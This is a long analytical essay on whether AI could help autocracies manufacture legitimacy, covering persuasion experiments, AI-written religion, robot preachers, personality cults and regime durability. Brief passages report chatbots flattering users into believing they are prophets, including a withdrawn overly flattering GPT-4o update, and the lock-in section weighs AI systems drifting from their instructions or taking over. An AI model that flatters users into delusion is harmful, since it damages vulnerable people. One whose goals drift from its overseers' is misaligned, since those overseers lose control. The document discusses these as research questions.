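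The only direct evidence here on repeated persuasion comes from Velez and colleagues, who surveyed their users every week and found no sign that the effect was building up. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more opportunities to persuade them had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as users who gave it the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. The persuasion consisted of brief mentions, however, and the effects of longer conversations might accumulate. Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future research.

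### When people know who is speaking

A chatbot's praise for a ruler, like the captured clergy's, should persuade few people who know that the ruler controls it. But a chatbot also gives reasons, which people may find convincing whatever they think of the source.

Telling people that a message came from an AI makes little difference to how much it persuades them. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans messages about public policies. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 points on average, and the effect did not differ significantly whether they were labeled as written by an AI, labeled as written by a human expert, or not labeled at all.

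Telling people what a chatbot is trying to do weakens its persuasion more than telling them it is an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk with a campaign's chatbot. It moved people by 12.6 points when they saw no label and by 13.1 when a prominent label identified it as AI. Almost everyone had already guessed that it was AI, so they learned nothing new from the label. A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions to argue for a particular position and conceal that it was trying to persuade. The effect fell to 6.3 points in this group, and people judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties for it.

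The participants may have reacted more to the attempt to conceal the goal than to the goal itself, and the experiment cannot separate the two. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that in Lin's election experiments, the AI persuaded participants even though they knew it would try to.

Hostility towards the source can also weaken persuasion. DiGiuseppe and Robison, in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), told some Americans that ChatGPT was biased towards the party they opposed. The chatbot then corrected their mistaken beliefs 28 percent less than it otherwise would have.

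Labeling a model as foreign did not make it less persuasive in one experiment. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) introduced the same model to 403 Americans as either the American "DiscoveryAI" or the Chinese "ZhengheAI". People initially thought the Chinese one was less well-meaning, but it changed their opinions just as much. However, the label named a private company, and many participants may not have connected it with the Chinese government.

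A chatbot that everyone knows the government runs would be closer to the cases that weakened persuasion, at least for people who dislike the government. If it lost half its effect, the limit in the simple calculation would fall from 16.7 points to 8.3. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suspect that people would get used to a disclosure they saw every day, so the loss might not last. The loss would be smaller among the ruler's supporters, who may see the government as a good source.

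### Would the results carry over to an autocracy?

The experiments on voters, policies and labels described here all took place in democracies, where participants could look up the other side afterwards. A regime could prevent that, but how much this would matter depends on why the effects fade. Censorship would not help if people simply forget, but if they drift back because friends and newspapers contradict the chatbot, removing those voices could make the effect of each conversation last much longer. In the simple calculation, raising the share of the effect that remains after a month from 40 to 80 percent would raise the limit from 16.7 points to 50. These experiments do not distinguish between the two explanations.

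A regime would find it harder to persuade people about their own government than about most of the 707 policy issues, because people have years of experience with their government but few have firm opinions on those issues. Lin's chatbots were more persuasive when they discussed a candidate's policies rather than personality, which suggests that AI would be better at defending a ruler's record than at making people revere him.

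A regime would also have trouble telling whether its chatbot was changing people's minds. The British participants could safely say that they rejected an argument, but someone talking with a government chatbot might assume that it keeps a record and soon pretend to agree. The regime would collect millions of apparent conversions without knowing how many were preference falsification, in which people misrepresent their real views.

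A regime that mainly wants people to act may not need to change their minds. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points in the larger of two experiments. Arguing from facts about the issue changed opinions most but was the least effective way to get people to sign. Most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause, although opinions changed mostly among those who had not.

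A government could use the same technique to get lukewarm supporters to a rally or a polling station, where their presence would count as public consent. It might have to persuade them again each time. In a study by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI raised far more for Save the Children than professional fundraisers did. But when the same people had another chance to give four and a half months later, the researchers could no longer detect any effect.

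## Can AI produce a religion or an ideology that people will follow?

A regime could easily produce a scripture or a political doctrine, since a language model can write one in minutes. Getting people to live by it would be much harder, because following a religion takes far more commitment than signing a petition. Followers give up time and money, keep rules they would sometimes rather break, and bring up their children to do the same.

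### What people already ask chatbots

OpenAI estimates that people sent ChatGPT about 70 million requests about religion a week in the year to September 2026 (Christian Post, *ChatGPT gets 70M requests about religion weekly*, 2026). About 45 percent concerned Islam, 34 percent Christianity, and 7 percent Hinduism, Judaism and Buddhism combined. People asked more about Islam near Ramadan and Eid al-Adha and more about Christianity near Easter, so many were probably believers preparing for a festival. Others may have been learning about someone else's religion, as Christian Today's *Half of Christian questions on ChatGPT are attempts to understand the Bible* points out. The figures also reveal little about small faiths. In *OpenAI’s Religion Report But No Breakdown for Pagan Requests*, Tejeda y Moreno (2026) asks how OpenAI recognised and counted questions about modern Paganism and witchcraft.

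About 22 million of the weekly requests were about studying religious texts, and 16 million were about practices and holidays. A similar number were about beliefs, meaning and spiritual guidance, the closest of the three to what people ask a priest. Most of these users seem to want help with an existing religion. A regime that edited a chatbot's answers about the Quran or the Bible would therefore start with a large audience, which it would not have if it invented a new religion.

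Some people go further and treat a chatbot as a religious teacher. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues) notes that millions of people use chatbots presented as spiritual guides or deities. AI-generated monks and pastors have also attracted large followings on social media, although following an account takes little commitment and some followers may not realise that the monk or pastor is not real. Believers can be hostile to an AI presented as clergy. In 2024 the website Catholic.com launched an AI "priest" and removed its clerical title within two days because of complaints. Yet nearly half of the practising American Christians surveyed by the Barna Group, a research firm, said they would trust AI with their spiritual growth.

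AI companies say they do not want their models to become religious authorities. OpenAI wrote in an analysis that AI should not become "an arbiter of religious truth". Berkowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Altman* that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, called ascribing religion to AI models a "safety issue". IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman Warns Against 'Religious Force' in AI* (2026) reports that he warned against treating AI as a religious authority after Grok, a rival company's chatbot, described Jesus as the Son of God at a user's request.

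Staying neutral is harder than these statements suggest. Researchers from Brigham Young University and the B. H. Roberts Foundation asked 20 models whether a user should convert from one faith to another. The models favoured the Catholic, Bahá'í and Sikh faiths, according to OSV News' *AI models overlook religion but also favor some faiths including Catholicism*. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) describes related studies in which models often left religion out of their answers when people asked about personal troubles such as grief or marriage. The researchers did not conclude that the models were biased against religion, and nobody has shown that any company intended these patterns. A government could favour one faith deliberately, and users would have just as much trouble noticing.

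### How states and official clergy have responded

A government ministry in Qatar backs FatwaTok, an AI service that answers questions about Islamic law. A fatwa is a qualified scholar's opinion on such a question, and believers can usually ask several scholars and compare their answers. Whoever runs a fatwa service decides which scholars' opinions it uses, so a ministry could leave out an inconvenient opinion without banning it.

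Egypt's Dar al-Ifta, the state body that issues fatwas, has ruled against relying on AI to interpret the Quran. It has good scholarly reasons for caution, since a model can invent a quotation or misattribute an opinion while sounding learned. The ruling also protects Dar al-Ifta's own position, because people who get their interpretations from a chatbot have less need for official scholars.

In September 2025 China's religious affairs authority issued a code of online conduct that bars clergy from using AI to preach and limits online preaching to sites with a government licence. The code fits the policy of sinicization, under which religion must serve the party's ideology. An official can listen to a sermon in church, but a pastor with AI tools could produce a hundred sermons in a week and send them to people who have never been inside the church. The code does not stop the state from using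 AI to write religious material itself.

These three governments disagree about the technology, but in each case an official body keeps the final say over doctrine. The Church of England is also an official church, but it has taken a looser approach. Its AI adviser, Simon Cross, told Asia Times that imposing rules from the top would be difficult and unwise because congregations have different needs. He prefers ethical principles that local churches can apply themselves. The British government does not depend on the church's sermons to stay in power, so it has little to lose from this looser approach.

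### Central authority or a way around it?

Some people expect chatbots to restore central control over religion, because a single system can give millions of believers the same approved answer. Others expect chatbots to let believers bypass the clergy altogether. Turkey is a good test because the Diyanet, the state agency that runs most of the country's mosques, already has unusual control over what Muslims there hear and read.

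A Diyanet chatbot that drew only on the agency's own rulings would strengthen that control. Even an imam who reads out the official sermon may soften a ruling for a worshipper who comes to him with a problem, or admit that he disagrees with it. A chatbot would give the official answer every time, including to people too embarrassed to ask an imam. If the agency kept a record of the questions, it would also learn what believers were worried about.

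But a Turkish believer with access to a foreign chatbot can ask it for opinions the Diyanet leaves out, such as how several schools of Islamic law differ on divorce, or what a verse means according to a theologian whose commentary the Diyanet has condemned. Although the agency's High Council can have printed copies of a translation destroyed, it cannot remove what a foreign model has already learned from the text. The Ottoman sultans had a similar problem with cheap printed books.

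Which view proves right depends largely on which chatbots people can use. If the state licensed only those that followed the Diyanet, the first view would be closer to the truth. Foreign chatbots might also strengthen the agency without anyone planning it. Waight and colleagues found that state-coordinated text on the web can affect a model's answers in the local language, and the Diyanet publishes a great deal in Turkish. A believer seeking a second opinion from a foreign chatbot might therefore get the Diyanet's opinion again without realizing it. It is unknown whether this happens with religious questions in Turkish.

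### Why people copy those who pay a price

Both views assume that people will accept religious teaching from a machine. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich's theory of credibility-enhancing displays gives a reason to doubt this. Henrich argued in 2009 that people evolved to learn from others but also need protection against liars. They therefore pay attention to what a person does as well as what she says, and are more likely to adopt her belief when she acts in a way that would be against her interests if she did not hold it.

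His standard example is a blue mushroom. If someone says the mushroom is safe, she could be lying. If she eats it, she almost certainly believes what she said, because a liar would be risking her life. A priest who gives up marriage, or a family that fasts for a month, gives similar evidence of sincere belief in a god nobody can see.

*Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* (Jackson, Yam and colleagues) reviews the evidence for this theory. People who as children saw adults act on their faith are more likely to be religious later. Among people who eventually left a religion, those who had seen more of this behavior stayed longer. However, children in such homes also hear more about religion and face more pressure to believe, so surveys cannot easily separate the effect of the adults' example from the rest of a devout upbringing.

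A machine cannot make sacrifices for a faith, because it has no appetite to deny during a fast and no salary to donate. If Henrich is right that people adopt a belief more readily when they see others make sacrifices for it, a chatbot could explain a doctrine perfectly and still fail to make anyone live by it. RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025) observes that trust in spiritual forces has always come through human institutions such as clergy and religious communities.

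### The robot preachers of Kyoto and Singapore

Jackson's team tested this in three studies, published in 2023, of people who heard or read a sermon from a human or a machine. One took place at the Kodaiji Temple in Kyoto, which had introduced Mindar in 2019. Mindar is a robot that looks like the Buddhist deity of mercy and delivers a 25-minute sermon on the Heart Sutra with special effects. A human preacher gave sermons in a nearby building. The researchers surveyed visitors leaving each building, paid them 1,000 yen (about $8) and invited them to give some of it to the temple.

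People who had seen the robot preach were less likely to donate. But people had chosen which building to enter, and only 39 percent of the robot's audience believed in God, compared with 62 percent of the human's. The two preachers also gave different sermons. The gap in donations remained after the researchers accounted for people's beliefs and earlier gifts, but the groups could have differed in other ways.

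The researchers therefore ran an experiment at a Taoist temple in Singapore. They decided at random which days would have a robot preacher and which a human one, and both delivered the same passages from the *Tao Te Ching*. Visitors who heard the robot gave less of their five-dollar payment to the temple. In the researchers' statistical model, the robot multiplied the expected donation by:

e^(−0.32) ≈ 0.73

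Donations were therefore about 27 percent lower. Visitors were also less willing to hand out flyers for the temple or pass on the sermon's message, though these effects were small.

In the third study, 274 Christians read a sermon online. Jackson wrote it, but the researchers told some participants that it was by a preacher and others that it was by an AI program. Participants then imagined hearing it at their own place of worship and rated how committed they would feel to their church and to Christianity.

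| | Kyoto | Singapore | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 398 | 239 | 274 |
| How people got a human or machine | Their own choice | Chance, by day | Chance, by person |
| Credibility of the machine, compared with the human | 0.4 points lower out of 5 | 1.15 points lower out of 5 | 3.15 points lower out of 10 |
| Commitment after the machine | 68% donated | Donations about 27% lower | 5.4 out of 10 |
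| Commitment after the human | 80% donated | Comparison group | 6.4 out of 10 |

The online study is the best evidence that the source matters, because everyone read the same words. Participants thought the AI was much less capable of thinking or feeling than the human, and this seemed to explain why they found it less credible. They also found it less likeable, which accounted for part of the drop in commitment. So Henrich's theory explains some of the result, but people may just have liked the human more.

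All three studies have weaknesses. The Singapore study lasted only two weeks, so the researchers randomised about fourteen days at most, and one unusually generous day could have affected the result. Their analysis treated each visitor as a separate trial, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is. The online study predates the release of ChatGPT, when few people had talked with a capable language model. People who have since used one every day for years might react differently. None of the studies followed people long enough to find out whether they left their religion.

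In the Kyoto study, however, the robot reduced donations mainly among people who considered human preachers highly credible, and made almost no difference among those who thought little of them. A regime whose clergy had already lost people's respect, like the Russian priests whom churchgoers mocked during the First World War, might therefore lose little by replacing them with machines.

A regime could also keep the human preacher and have AI write the sermon. The congregation would still see a man who had given up marriage or wealth for his faith, but it would hear whatever the regime wanted. The online study suggests that commitment dropped because people learned that a machine was the author, so the regime would have good reason to hide AI's role.

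### Do religious people want a machine's advice?

Zheng and colleagues seem at first to contradict the temple studies. They surveyed 695 Americans in March and September 2025 and found that people who were more religious asked chatbots for moral advice more often. They measured religiosity by how often people prayed and attended services, and advice-seeking on a seven-point scale from "never" to "once a day or more". The correlation was 0.31 in March and 0.33 in September, so the two measures shared only about a tenth of their variation. The link remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, income, social status and politics.

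Religious people asked for more moral advice in general, from family and friends as well as chatbots. To see how much of the link this explained, the researchers divided it into separate paths. In the March survey, one extra point on the religious scale went with about 0.32 extra points on the AI scale:

0.32 ≈ 0.23 (asking everyone more) + 0.07 (seeing AI as an authority) + 0.02 (everything else)

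The general habit of asking therefore accounted for about 70 percent of the link. In September it accounted for about 45 percent, and the view of AI as a moral authority for about 23 percent. But once the researchers controlled for age, politics and other characteristics, religious people in September were no longer clearly more inclined to see AI as an authority, so the habit of asking is the more reliable explanation.

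Surveys taken at one moment cannot show that religion causes people to consult chatbots. Most participants were Christian and all were American, so the results may not apply to Muslims in Egypt or Buddhists in Japan. The researchers also measured how often people asked for advice, but not whether they took it.

The two sets of results are compatible because asking for advice is different from accepting someone as an example. A woman might ask a chatbot or a neighbour whether to lend her brother money without wanting either adviser to lead her church. In Zheng's September survey, the link between religious behaviour and asking AI was stronger among people who had easier access to other sources of advice. This suggests they were adding AI to those sources, although the pattern did not appear with the other measures of religiosity and advice-seeking.

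A regime could probably use AI more successfully to guide existing believers than to convert anyone. Small changes in the advice a chatbot gives them might matter over many years. If it always told users that a good believer obeys the authorities, obedience could come to seem an ordinary part of their religion. They would still learn the religion itself from parents and neighbours who acted on it.

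### AI videos of a military ruler

A political leader can also attract devotion, and people have already used AI to produce a large amount of material encouraging it. Captain Ibrahim Traoré took power in Burkina Faso in a coup in September 2022. In 2025, AI-generated videos and songs praising him spread widely on YouTube, TikTok and Facebook. Some imitated the voices of American pop stars, and others credited him with speeches he had not given or projects his government had not built. Similar videos have praised other African military rulers.

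Traoré's government may have had little to do with many of them. Journalists and fact-checkers traced some to channels outside Burkina Faso that earn advertising money from views. They linked other parts of the online campaign for him to pro-Russian networks and to activists who support his government. Nobody has publicly established what share each group produced. If strangers can make money by praising a ruler, he can gain part of a personality cult without paying for it.

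It is also unclear whether the videos win Traoré support. Millions of views might come from admirers, from people who found a fake song funny, or from automated accounts. Many viewers live in other countries and have no say in whether he stays in power. Traoré was already popular with many young Africans because he had expelled French troops and talked of economic independence, so the videos may be more a result of his popularity than a cause of it. In April 2025, after his government said it had foiled a coup, supporters held a large rally in the capital, but nobody can tell how many came because of the videos.

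The experiments on persuasion give some reason for doubt. Lin's chatbots were more persuasive when they discussed a candidate's policies than when they discussed personality, and nationalist clips did not improve Chinese viewers' opinion of their government. The videos could still help Traoré if they convinced army officers, even those who don't admire him, that removing him would enrage the public.

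### What dictators learn from their cults

The political scientists Charles Crabtree, Holger Kern and David Siegel suggest another use for a cult in *Cults of Personality, Preference Falsification, and the Dictator's Dilemma* (2020). The dilemma is that people who fear a dictator hide their opinions from him, so he cannot tell who is loyal. In their theory, public worship helps him tell because people find it unpleasant to praise someone they hate, and some find it harder than others. For example, someone who hesitates over a poem praising the leader may reveal that he is disloyal.

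Suppose a ruler has 100 officials, of whom 60 are loyal. He orders each one to compose and recite a tribute. All 60 loyal officials do it convincingly, and so do 20 of the 40 disloyal ones. Of the 80 who pass, 60 are loyal, so an official who passes has a 75 percent chance of being loyal, up from 60 percent before the test. The ruler also learns that the 20 who fail are disloyal.

This differs from Wedeen's account of Syria, where the regime cared mainly about outward compliance. In Crabtree's theory, the ruler benefits because some people praise him unconvincingly, which helps him judge who is loyal. He may still misjudge them, since a shy loyalist can sound insincere and an ambitious liar can sound enthusiastic. A ruler who promotes whoever praises him best could fill his government with people who are good at faking loyalty.

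AI would make this test much less useful for written tributes, because every official could ask a chatbot for a moving poem and all 100 would pass. The ruler would still know only that each official had a 60 percent chance of being loyal. He would learn more by making officials perform in person, perhaps with a camera on their faces. He would learn nothing about his own staff's loyalty from the thousands of AI videos that strangers make about him.

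### A different doctrine for each person

A regime could use AI to give each citizen a personal version of its ideology. A chatbot might tell a farmer that the leader will protect village life and tell an engineer that the leader will build the cities of the future. In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the political scientist Michael Chwe gives a reason to think that this personalization would weaken an ideology. He argues that public rituals, such as the coronations described earlier, work largely by creating common knowledge, which means that everyone in a group knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

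Common knowledge matters when people want to do something only if enough others will do it as well. Suppose there are 100 army officers, and each will defend the ruler during a coup only if he believes the ruler is rightful and expects at least 60 officers to defend him. The ruler could try either of the following:

| | Private chatbot messages | Public ceremony |
|---|---|---|
| Officers who believe the ruler is rightful | 80 | 65 |
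| How many supporters each believer expects | 50 | 65 |
| Officers who defend the ruler | 0 | 65 |

The ceremony convinces fewer officers than the private messages do, but those it convinces can see one another's enthusiasm. The private messages fail completely because each officer has to guess what the others think and underestimates how many are convinced. The townspeople who knelt to a king they rejected made the opposite mistake, each overestimating how much the others supported him.

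The ruler might try to fix this by having the chatbot tell each officer that 80 of his colleagues support the regime. But an officer could reasonably suspect that the chatbot would say this whether or not it was true. Announcing the figure on television would help more, because even officers who doubted it would know that everyone else had heard it.

Contradictory doctrines also create problems when people talk to one another. If the chatbot promises land reform to tenants and secure property to landlords, the first tenant to discuss these promises with a landlord will discover that one of them has been misled. A shared text prevents this, and it lets followers correct one another, since they cannot accuse a neighbour of heresy unless they agree on what the doctrine is.

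Personalisation might help a regime by making opposition harder to organise. Citizens who had heard different promises would have different complaints and might struggle to agree on a list of demands, though they could still agree that the government had lied to them.

Religions have long combined a common doctrine with individual attention. A Catholic congregation hears the same Mass, and each member can confess to a priest in private. An AI-enabled regime could copy this by teaching one doctrine in public and using chatbots to answer each person's doubts about it. China has moved some way in this direction. In 2024 a research institute under its internet regulator introduced a language model trained on Xi Jinping's political thought, which can explain a fixed doctrine to anyone with access. Since tailoring made little difference in the large British study, a regime would have little reason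 to replace a common doctrine with personal ones.

### Religions that nobody ordered

Several belief systems have formed around AI without any government's help. During 2025, some heavy users of ChatGPT came to believe that it was divine or that it had awakened them as prophets. OECD's *ChatGPT-Induced Religious Psychosis Sparks Mental Health Concerns* (2025) records testimonies on Reddit and a Rolling Stone article about such users, some of whom thought they had a special "spark". TechRadar's *Why some people are treating ChatGPT like a God* cautions against assuming that everyone who describes AI in spiritual terms is ill, because people have often brought new technology into their spiritual lives.

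Some of these users formed loose online communities with a shared vocabulary of spirals, recursion and awakening. *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, an essay Adele Lopez posted on the forum LessWrong in September 2025, describes users sharing manifestos that their chatbots had written, along with prompts that would bring out a similar personality in someone else's chatbot. A person who tried one of these prompts might get the same mystical language and take it as confirmation that the first user had discovered something real.

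The chatbots probably had no common plan. Language models learn from a great deal of mystical and science-fiction writing, and post-training often makes them agreeable, so a user who hints at a cosmic secret may get an enthusiastic reply. Each such reply encourages the user to go further. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering. Models can also drift in this direction without a human involved. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that when two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked freely with each other, their conversations tended to turn to consciousness, gratitude and spiritual themes.

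Moltbook, a social network for AI agents (systems that act on a user's behalf with little supervision), opened in January 2026. Within days, agents on the site had produced a religion called Crustafarianism, with its own scripture and prophets. It was based on jokes about lobsters and on the agents' loss of memory between conversations. Many observers said that machines had invented it for themselves.

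That description is hard to verify. People had set up the agents and could tell them what to post, and security researchers found that humans could also post while posing as agents. Even if an agent wrote every word, it had been trained on text about thousands of religions and could imitate one on request. The agents also had nothing to give up for their beliefs, so they could not offer the kind of display Henrich considers important. Moltbook shows that AI systems can quickly produce the text and titles of a religion and that other systems will join in, but it is poor evidence that people would follow one.

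The spiral communities are better evidence, because their members were human and some, according to relatives, lost marriages and friendships over their beliefs. By Henrich's reasoning, a follower who sacrifices a marriage for a belief shows a commitment that a chatbot cannot, and could make the belief more convincing to others. But the communities were small compared with the number of people using chatbots, and many of their members may have been lonely or unwell. Nobody knows how many would have stayed for years, or obeyed an instruction that went against their interests.

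A ruler would also have found these beliefs awkward to use. The chatbots tended to tell each user that he or she was the chosen one. Thousands of people who each think they are a prophet are unlikely to agree on whom to obey, and any of them might reject the ruler as a false prophet.

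## Would AI make manufactured legitimacy last longer than it used to?

Most autocracies do not last long. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) covers 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. The median regime lasted 14 years. The paper counts a regime as over when the basic rules about who can lead the country change, so Iran's monarchy and the clerical government that replaced it in 1979 are two regimes.

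Military regimes, in which officers rule collectively, had about a 13 percent chance of falling in any given year, compared with about 2 percent for monarchies. Regimes survived the fall of their leader about half the time.

Autocracies that come from violent social revolutions last much longer than other autocracies. In *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*, Levitsky and Way (2022) found 20 such regimes among 355 autocracies since 1900, including the Soviet Union, China, Cuba and Vietnam. About 71 percent of them survived for at least 30 years, compared with 19 percent of the rest. Inkstick's *Revolutions and Lasting Change, Part II* gives an average lifespan of nearly 40 years for the revolutionary regimes and 15 years for the others.

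These figures allow a rough comparison with the much longer lifespans that some writers expect of AI-enabled regimes. If a regime has the same chance *h* of falling every year, its chance of lasting *n* years is:

(1 − h)ⁿ

A 71 percent chance of lasting 30 years implies that *h* is about 1.1 percent, and a 19 percent chance implies about 5.4 percent. The table extends the calculation.

| Regime | Chance of falling each year | Half have fallen after | Share lasting a century |
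|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 13% | 5 years | Almost none |
| Not revolutionary | 5.4% | 13 years | 0.4% |
| Monarchy | 2% | 34 years | 13% |
| Revolutionary | 1.1% | 61 years | 32% |
| Hypothetical thousand-year regime | 0.07% | 1,000 years | 93% |

The last column is only an extrapolation, because real risks change over time and none of the 20 revolutionary regimes has yet lasted a century. Still, for a regime to have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, its annual risk of ending would have to be about one-sixteenth that of the revolutionary regimes.

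Levitsky and Way attribute the revolutionary regimes' durability more to united leadership, loyal security forces and a lack of organised rivals than to popular belief. Revolutionary governments attack powerful interests at home and abroad, which often leads to war. War destroys some of them, such as the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia, but the survivors come out with those three advantages. After Germany invaded in June 1941, a few Soviet leaders went to the country house of Stalin, who had refused to prepare for the invasion. By one account he seemed to expect them to arrest him, but they kept him in charge.

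A group that used AI to seize power from inside the state might be able to build loyal security forces out of machines and use surveillance to break up rival organisations. But its leaders would not have fought such a war together against a common enemy, and each of them might want sole control of the AI.

### Succession and defection

The economist Bryan Caplan asked whether totalitarian regimes have been short-lived because of an inherent weakness or bad luck. Hitler's regime lasted less than 13 years because he lost a war. The Soviet and Chinese regimes lasted longer but became much less brutal after Stalin and Mao died. In a 2005 summary for the economics website Econlib, Caplan concluded that "succession is the key to longevity", and that the most dangerous technologies would be those that helped a regime solve the problem of succession.

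Succession matters less for ordinary dictators. Anders Sandberg found, in an analysis cited in *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023), that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people did not age. Most would still lose power in some other way. But Geddes, Wright and Frantz found in *Why Dictatorships Fall* (2018) that a dictator's death is especially likely to cause a crisis if he had concentrated power in his own hands, as a ruler with an automated army probably would.

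AI could make succession safer by enforcing a rule about who takes power. If a ruler's drones would obey only his eldest daughter after his death, his generals would have less reason to prepare for a struggle. But the daughter would gain a great deal if her father died early, and anyone who could change the instruction could choose the next ruler. The ruler might instead leave decisions to an AI system trained on his views, since it would not age. His family and allies would then have to accept that none of them would ever rule.

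AI would also reduce the risk of defection wherever it replaced people who could refuse orders, though the regime would still depend on the people who maintained the machines. It would help less with clergy. Although a chatbot cannot join a revolt as French parish priests did in 1789, the real priests would remain, and their refusal could still hurt the ruler.

### Foreign ideas and broken promises

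Caplan thought totalitarian regimes had to let promising officials learn about the outside world to keep up with richer rivals, but that what those officials learned could destroy their faith in the system. Finnveden and colleagues cite his argument that Soviet party members lost faith partly because people in other societies were obviously richer and happier.

AI could ease this dilemma by doing research that used to require well-travelled scientists and officials. The systems would still have to learn from foreign work, but a regime could give its AI a foreign physics journal without giving it to a future minister. The regime would find it harder to hide that a neighbouring country was richer. Caplan considered world government the great political danger because people living under it would have no other country to compare it with.

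Prosperity at home also matters. In a review of research, *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?*, Geddes (1999) found strong evidence that regime changes of all kinds are more likely during economic downturns. AI could make a country rich enough to avoid many such downturns. But MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, warn that AI could greatly reduce the share of income that people earn from work, with most income going instead to the owners of capital and land unless governments redistributed it. Without redistribution, a government that had promised everyone a share would break that promise even during a boom. Economic crises do not always bring down a regime, though. China's Communist Party survived the catastrophe caused by its own economic campaign, the Great Leap Forward.

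### Could a regime store its values in a machine?

The most ambitious argument for durability is that AI could remove nearly all of these dangers at once. Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, would make it possible to keep an institution's values unchanged for millions of years. The argument depends on the following steps.

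| Step | What it requires |
|---|---|
| The regime records its values without loss | Reliable storage, with copies in many places |
| AI systems pursue those values | Developers who can align the systems with what the ruler wants |
| The systems stay loyal as they learn | No drift, or a way to detect and correct it |
| Nobody can stop them | Military and economic dominance over everyone else |

Storage is the easiest step. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year that a copy of a record becomes corrupted. If the regime keeps three copies and restores whichever version the majority agree on, it loses the original only if at least two fail in the same year:

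3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

That is a 0.03 percent chance, and with five copies it falls to about 0.001 percent. A regime could also store much more than a text, such as an AI system that had learned its founders' views in great detail. A future government could ask that system what the founders would think of a new technology, which nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible.

Alignment is much less certain. Finnveden and colleagues wrote in 2023 that humans knew less about controlling advanced AI than about controlling each other. They think a dominant regime would find alignment easier than AI companies do, because it would need only human-level systems, could spend years testing them and could ban competitors. But a regime would have to become dominant first, perhaps while racing against less careful rivals. If its systems turned out to have goals different from the regime's,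 the likely result would be rule by those systems rather than a return to ordinary politics.

A ruler would also have to decide what the AI systems should be loyal to. If they obey his commands, the regime's values can change whenever he changes his mind or an heir takes over. If they follow a fixed set of values, they may refuse to obey him. Few rulers would want that, and Finnveden and colleagues accept that perhaps almost nobody would choose to build an institution whose goal they could not later change.

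To prevent drift, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a regime could save a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. But the saved model would know nothing about recent events, and learning about them might alter its judgement. Finnveden and colleagues propose briefing several copies in different ways and letting them vote. This works well if the copies make different mistakes, but the majority would be wrong if they all came from the same flawed training or all found the same rebellious argument convincing.

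An especially cautious regime could forbid its AI systems to consider new philosophical ideas, or even halt technological progress so that the systems never had to apply its stored values to an unfamiliar situation. But any rival that kept developing new technology would eventually overtake it, so this extreme stability requires control of the whole world, or nearly all of it.

Finnveden and colleagues are confident about storage and about a dominant regime's ability to defend itself, but less confident about alignment and drift. They argue that such a regime is feasible, not that anyone is likely to build one. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* puts the chance of lasting totalitarianism below 1 percent, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation. Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* lists lock-in among the weakest points in its writer's case, though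 he thinks it is possible. But a regime could outlast its predecessors even if some steps in the argument for lock-in fail. It could use moderately reliable AI to survive for a few decades and improve the systems during that time.

### Would the belief last too?

Legitimacy depends on what people believe, so a regime that preserved its values in machines would not necessarily preserve its legitimacy. An AI teacher could give the same lesson on the founder's greatness for 200 years. This would solve a problem for rulers, since human teachers lose enthusiasm, add their own opinions and retire. Lessons can also have lasting effects, as German attitudes showed long after the Nazi period.

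But a doctrine that never changes may become less convincing as its audience changes. If Beetham is right that a ruler's claim has to fit standards people already hold, a doctrine that justified hereditary rule to farmers might sound absurd to their great-grandchildren in a city. Successful religions have adapted by reinterpreting old texts. A regime that let its AI do the same would keep more of its audience but less of its original doctrine, while one that forbade reinterpretation could preserve the doctrine but eventually lose all its believers.

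Censorship might slow this process by keeping people from hearing other ideas, but it would not stop them from noticing that they were poor after the founder had promised prosperity. Doctrines about God or the nation's destiny should last longer than promises about wages, because people can't check them as directly against daily life.

### What the ruler cannot find out

A regime can respond to a loss of public belief only if it knows about the loss. Rulers have always had trouble detecting it because subordinates hide bad news and frightened citizens hide their opinions. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that AI conceals this problem instead of solving it. Local officials report fewer incidents if the central government demands stability, and exaggerate threats if it demands vigilance. Companies that sell surveillance systems overstate how well they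 work. The ruler then sees a precise score calculated from distorted information.

More data would not necessarily give a ruler a more accurate estimate of opposition. Suppose 30 percent of citizens oppose the ruler, but half of those hide it in everything they say and write. A survey of 1,000 people would find about 15 percent opposed, with a margin of error of about two points. An AI system that read the messages of ten million people would also find about 15 percent, but with a margin of about 0.02 points, so the ruler would be much more confident in the same wrong estimate.

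Censorship could cause a similar error if the ruler asked a chatbot for advice. A model trained mostly on his approved newspapers might repeat their claims that a policy was popular. Officials who followed the model's advice would write reports that agreed with it. Those reports could then be used to train the next version, whose answers would look to the ruler like independent evidence for his original mistake.

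AI could improve some of the information rulers get. A system that read bank records and hospital admissions directly would give local officials fewer chances to hide a recession or an epidemic. It could also infer discontent from behaviour that people do not think to disguise. But once people learned that the state was watching a particular signal, they would start faking it too. Rulers should therefore learn more from AI about the economy than about what people think of them.

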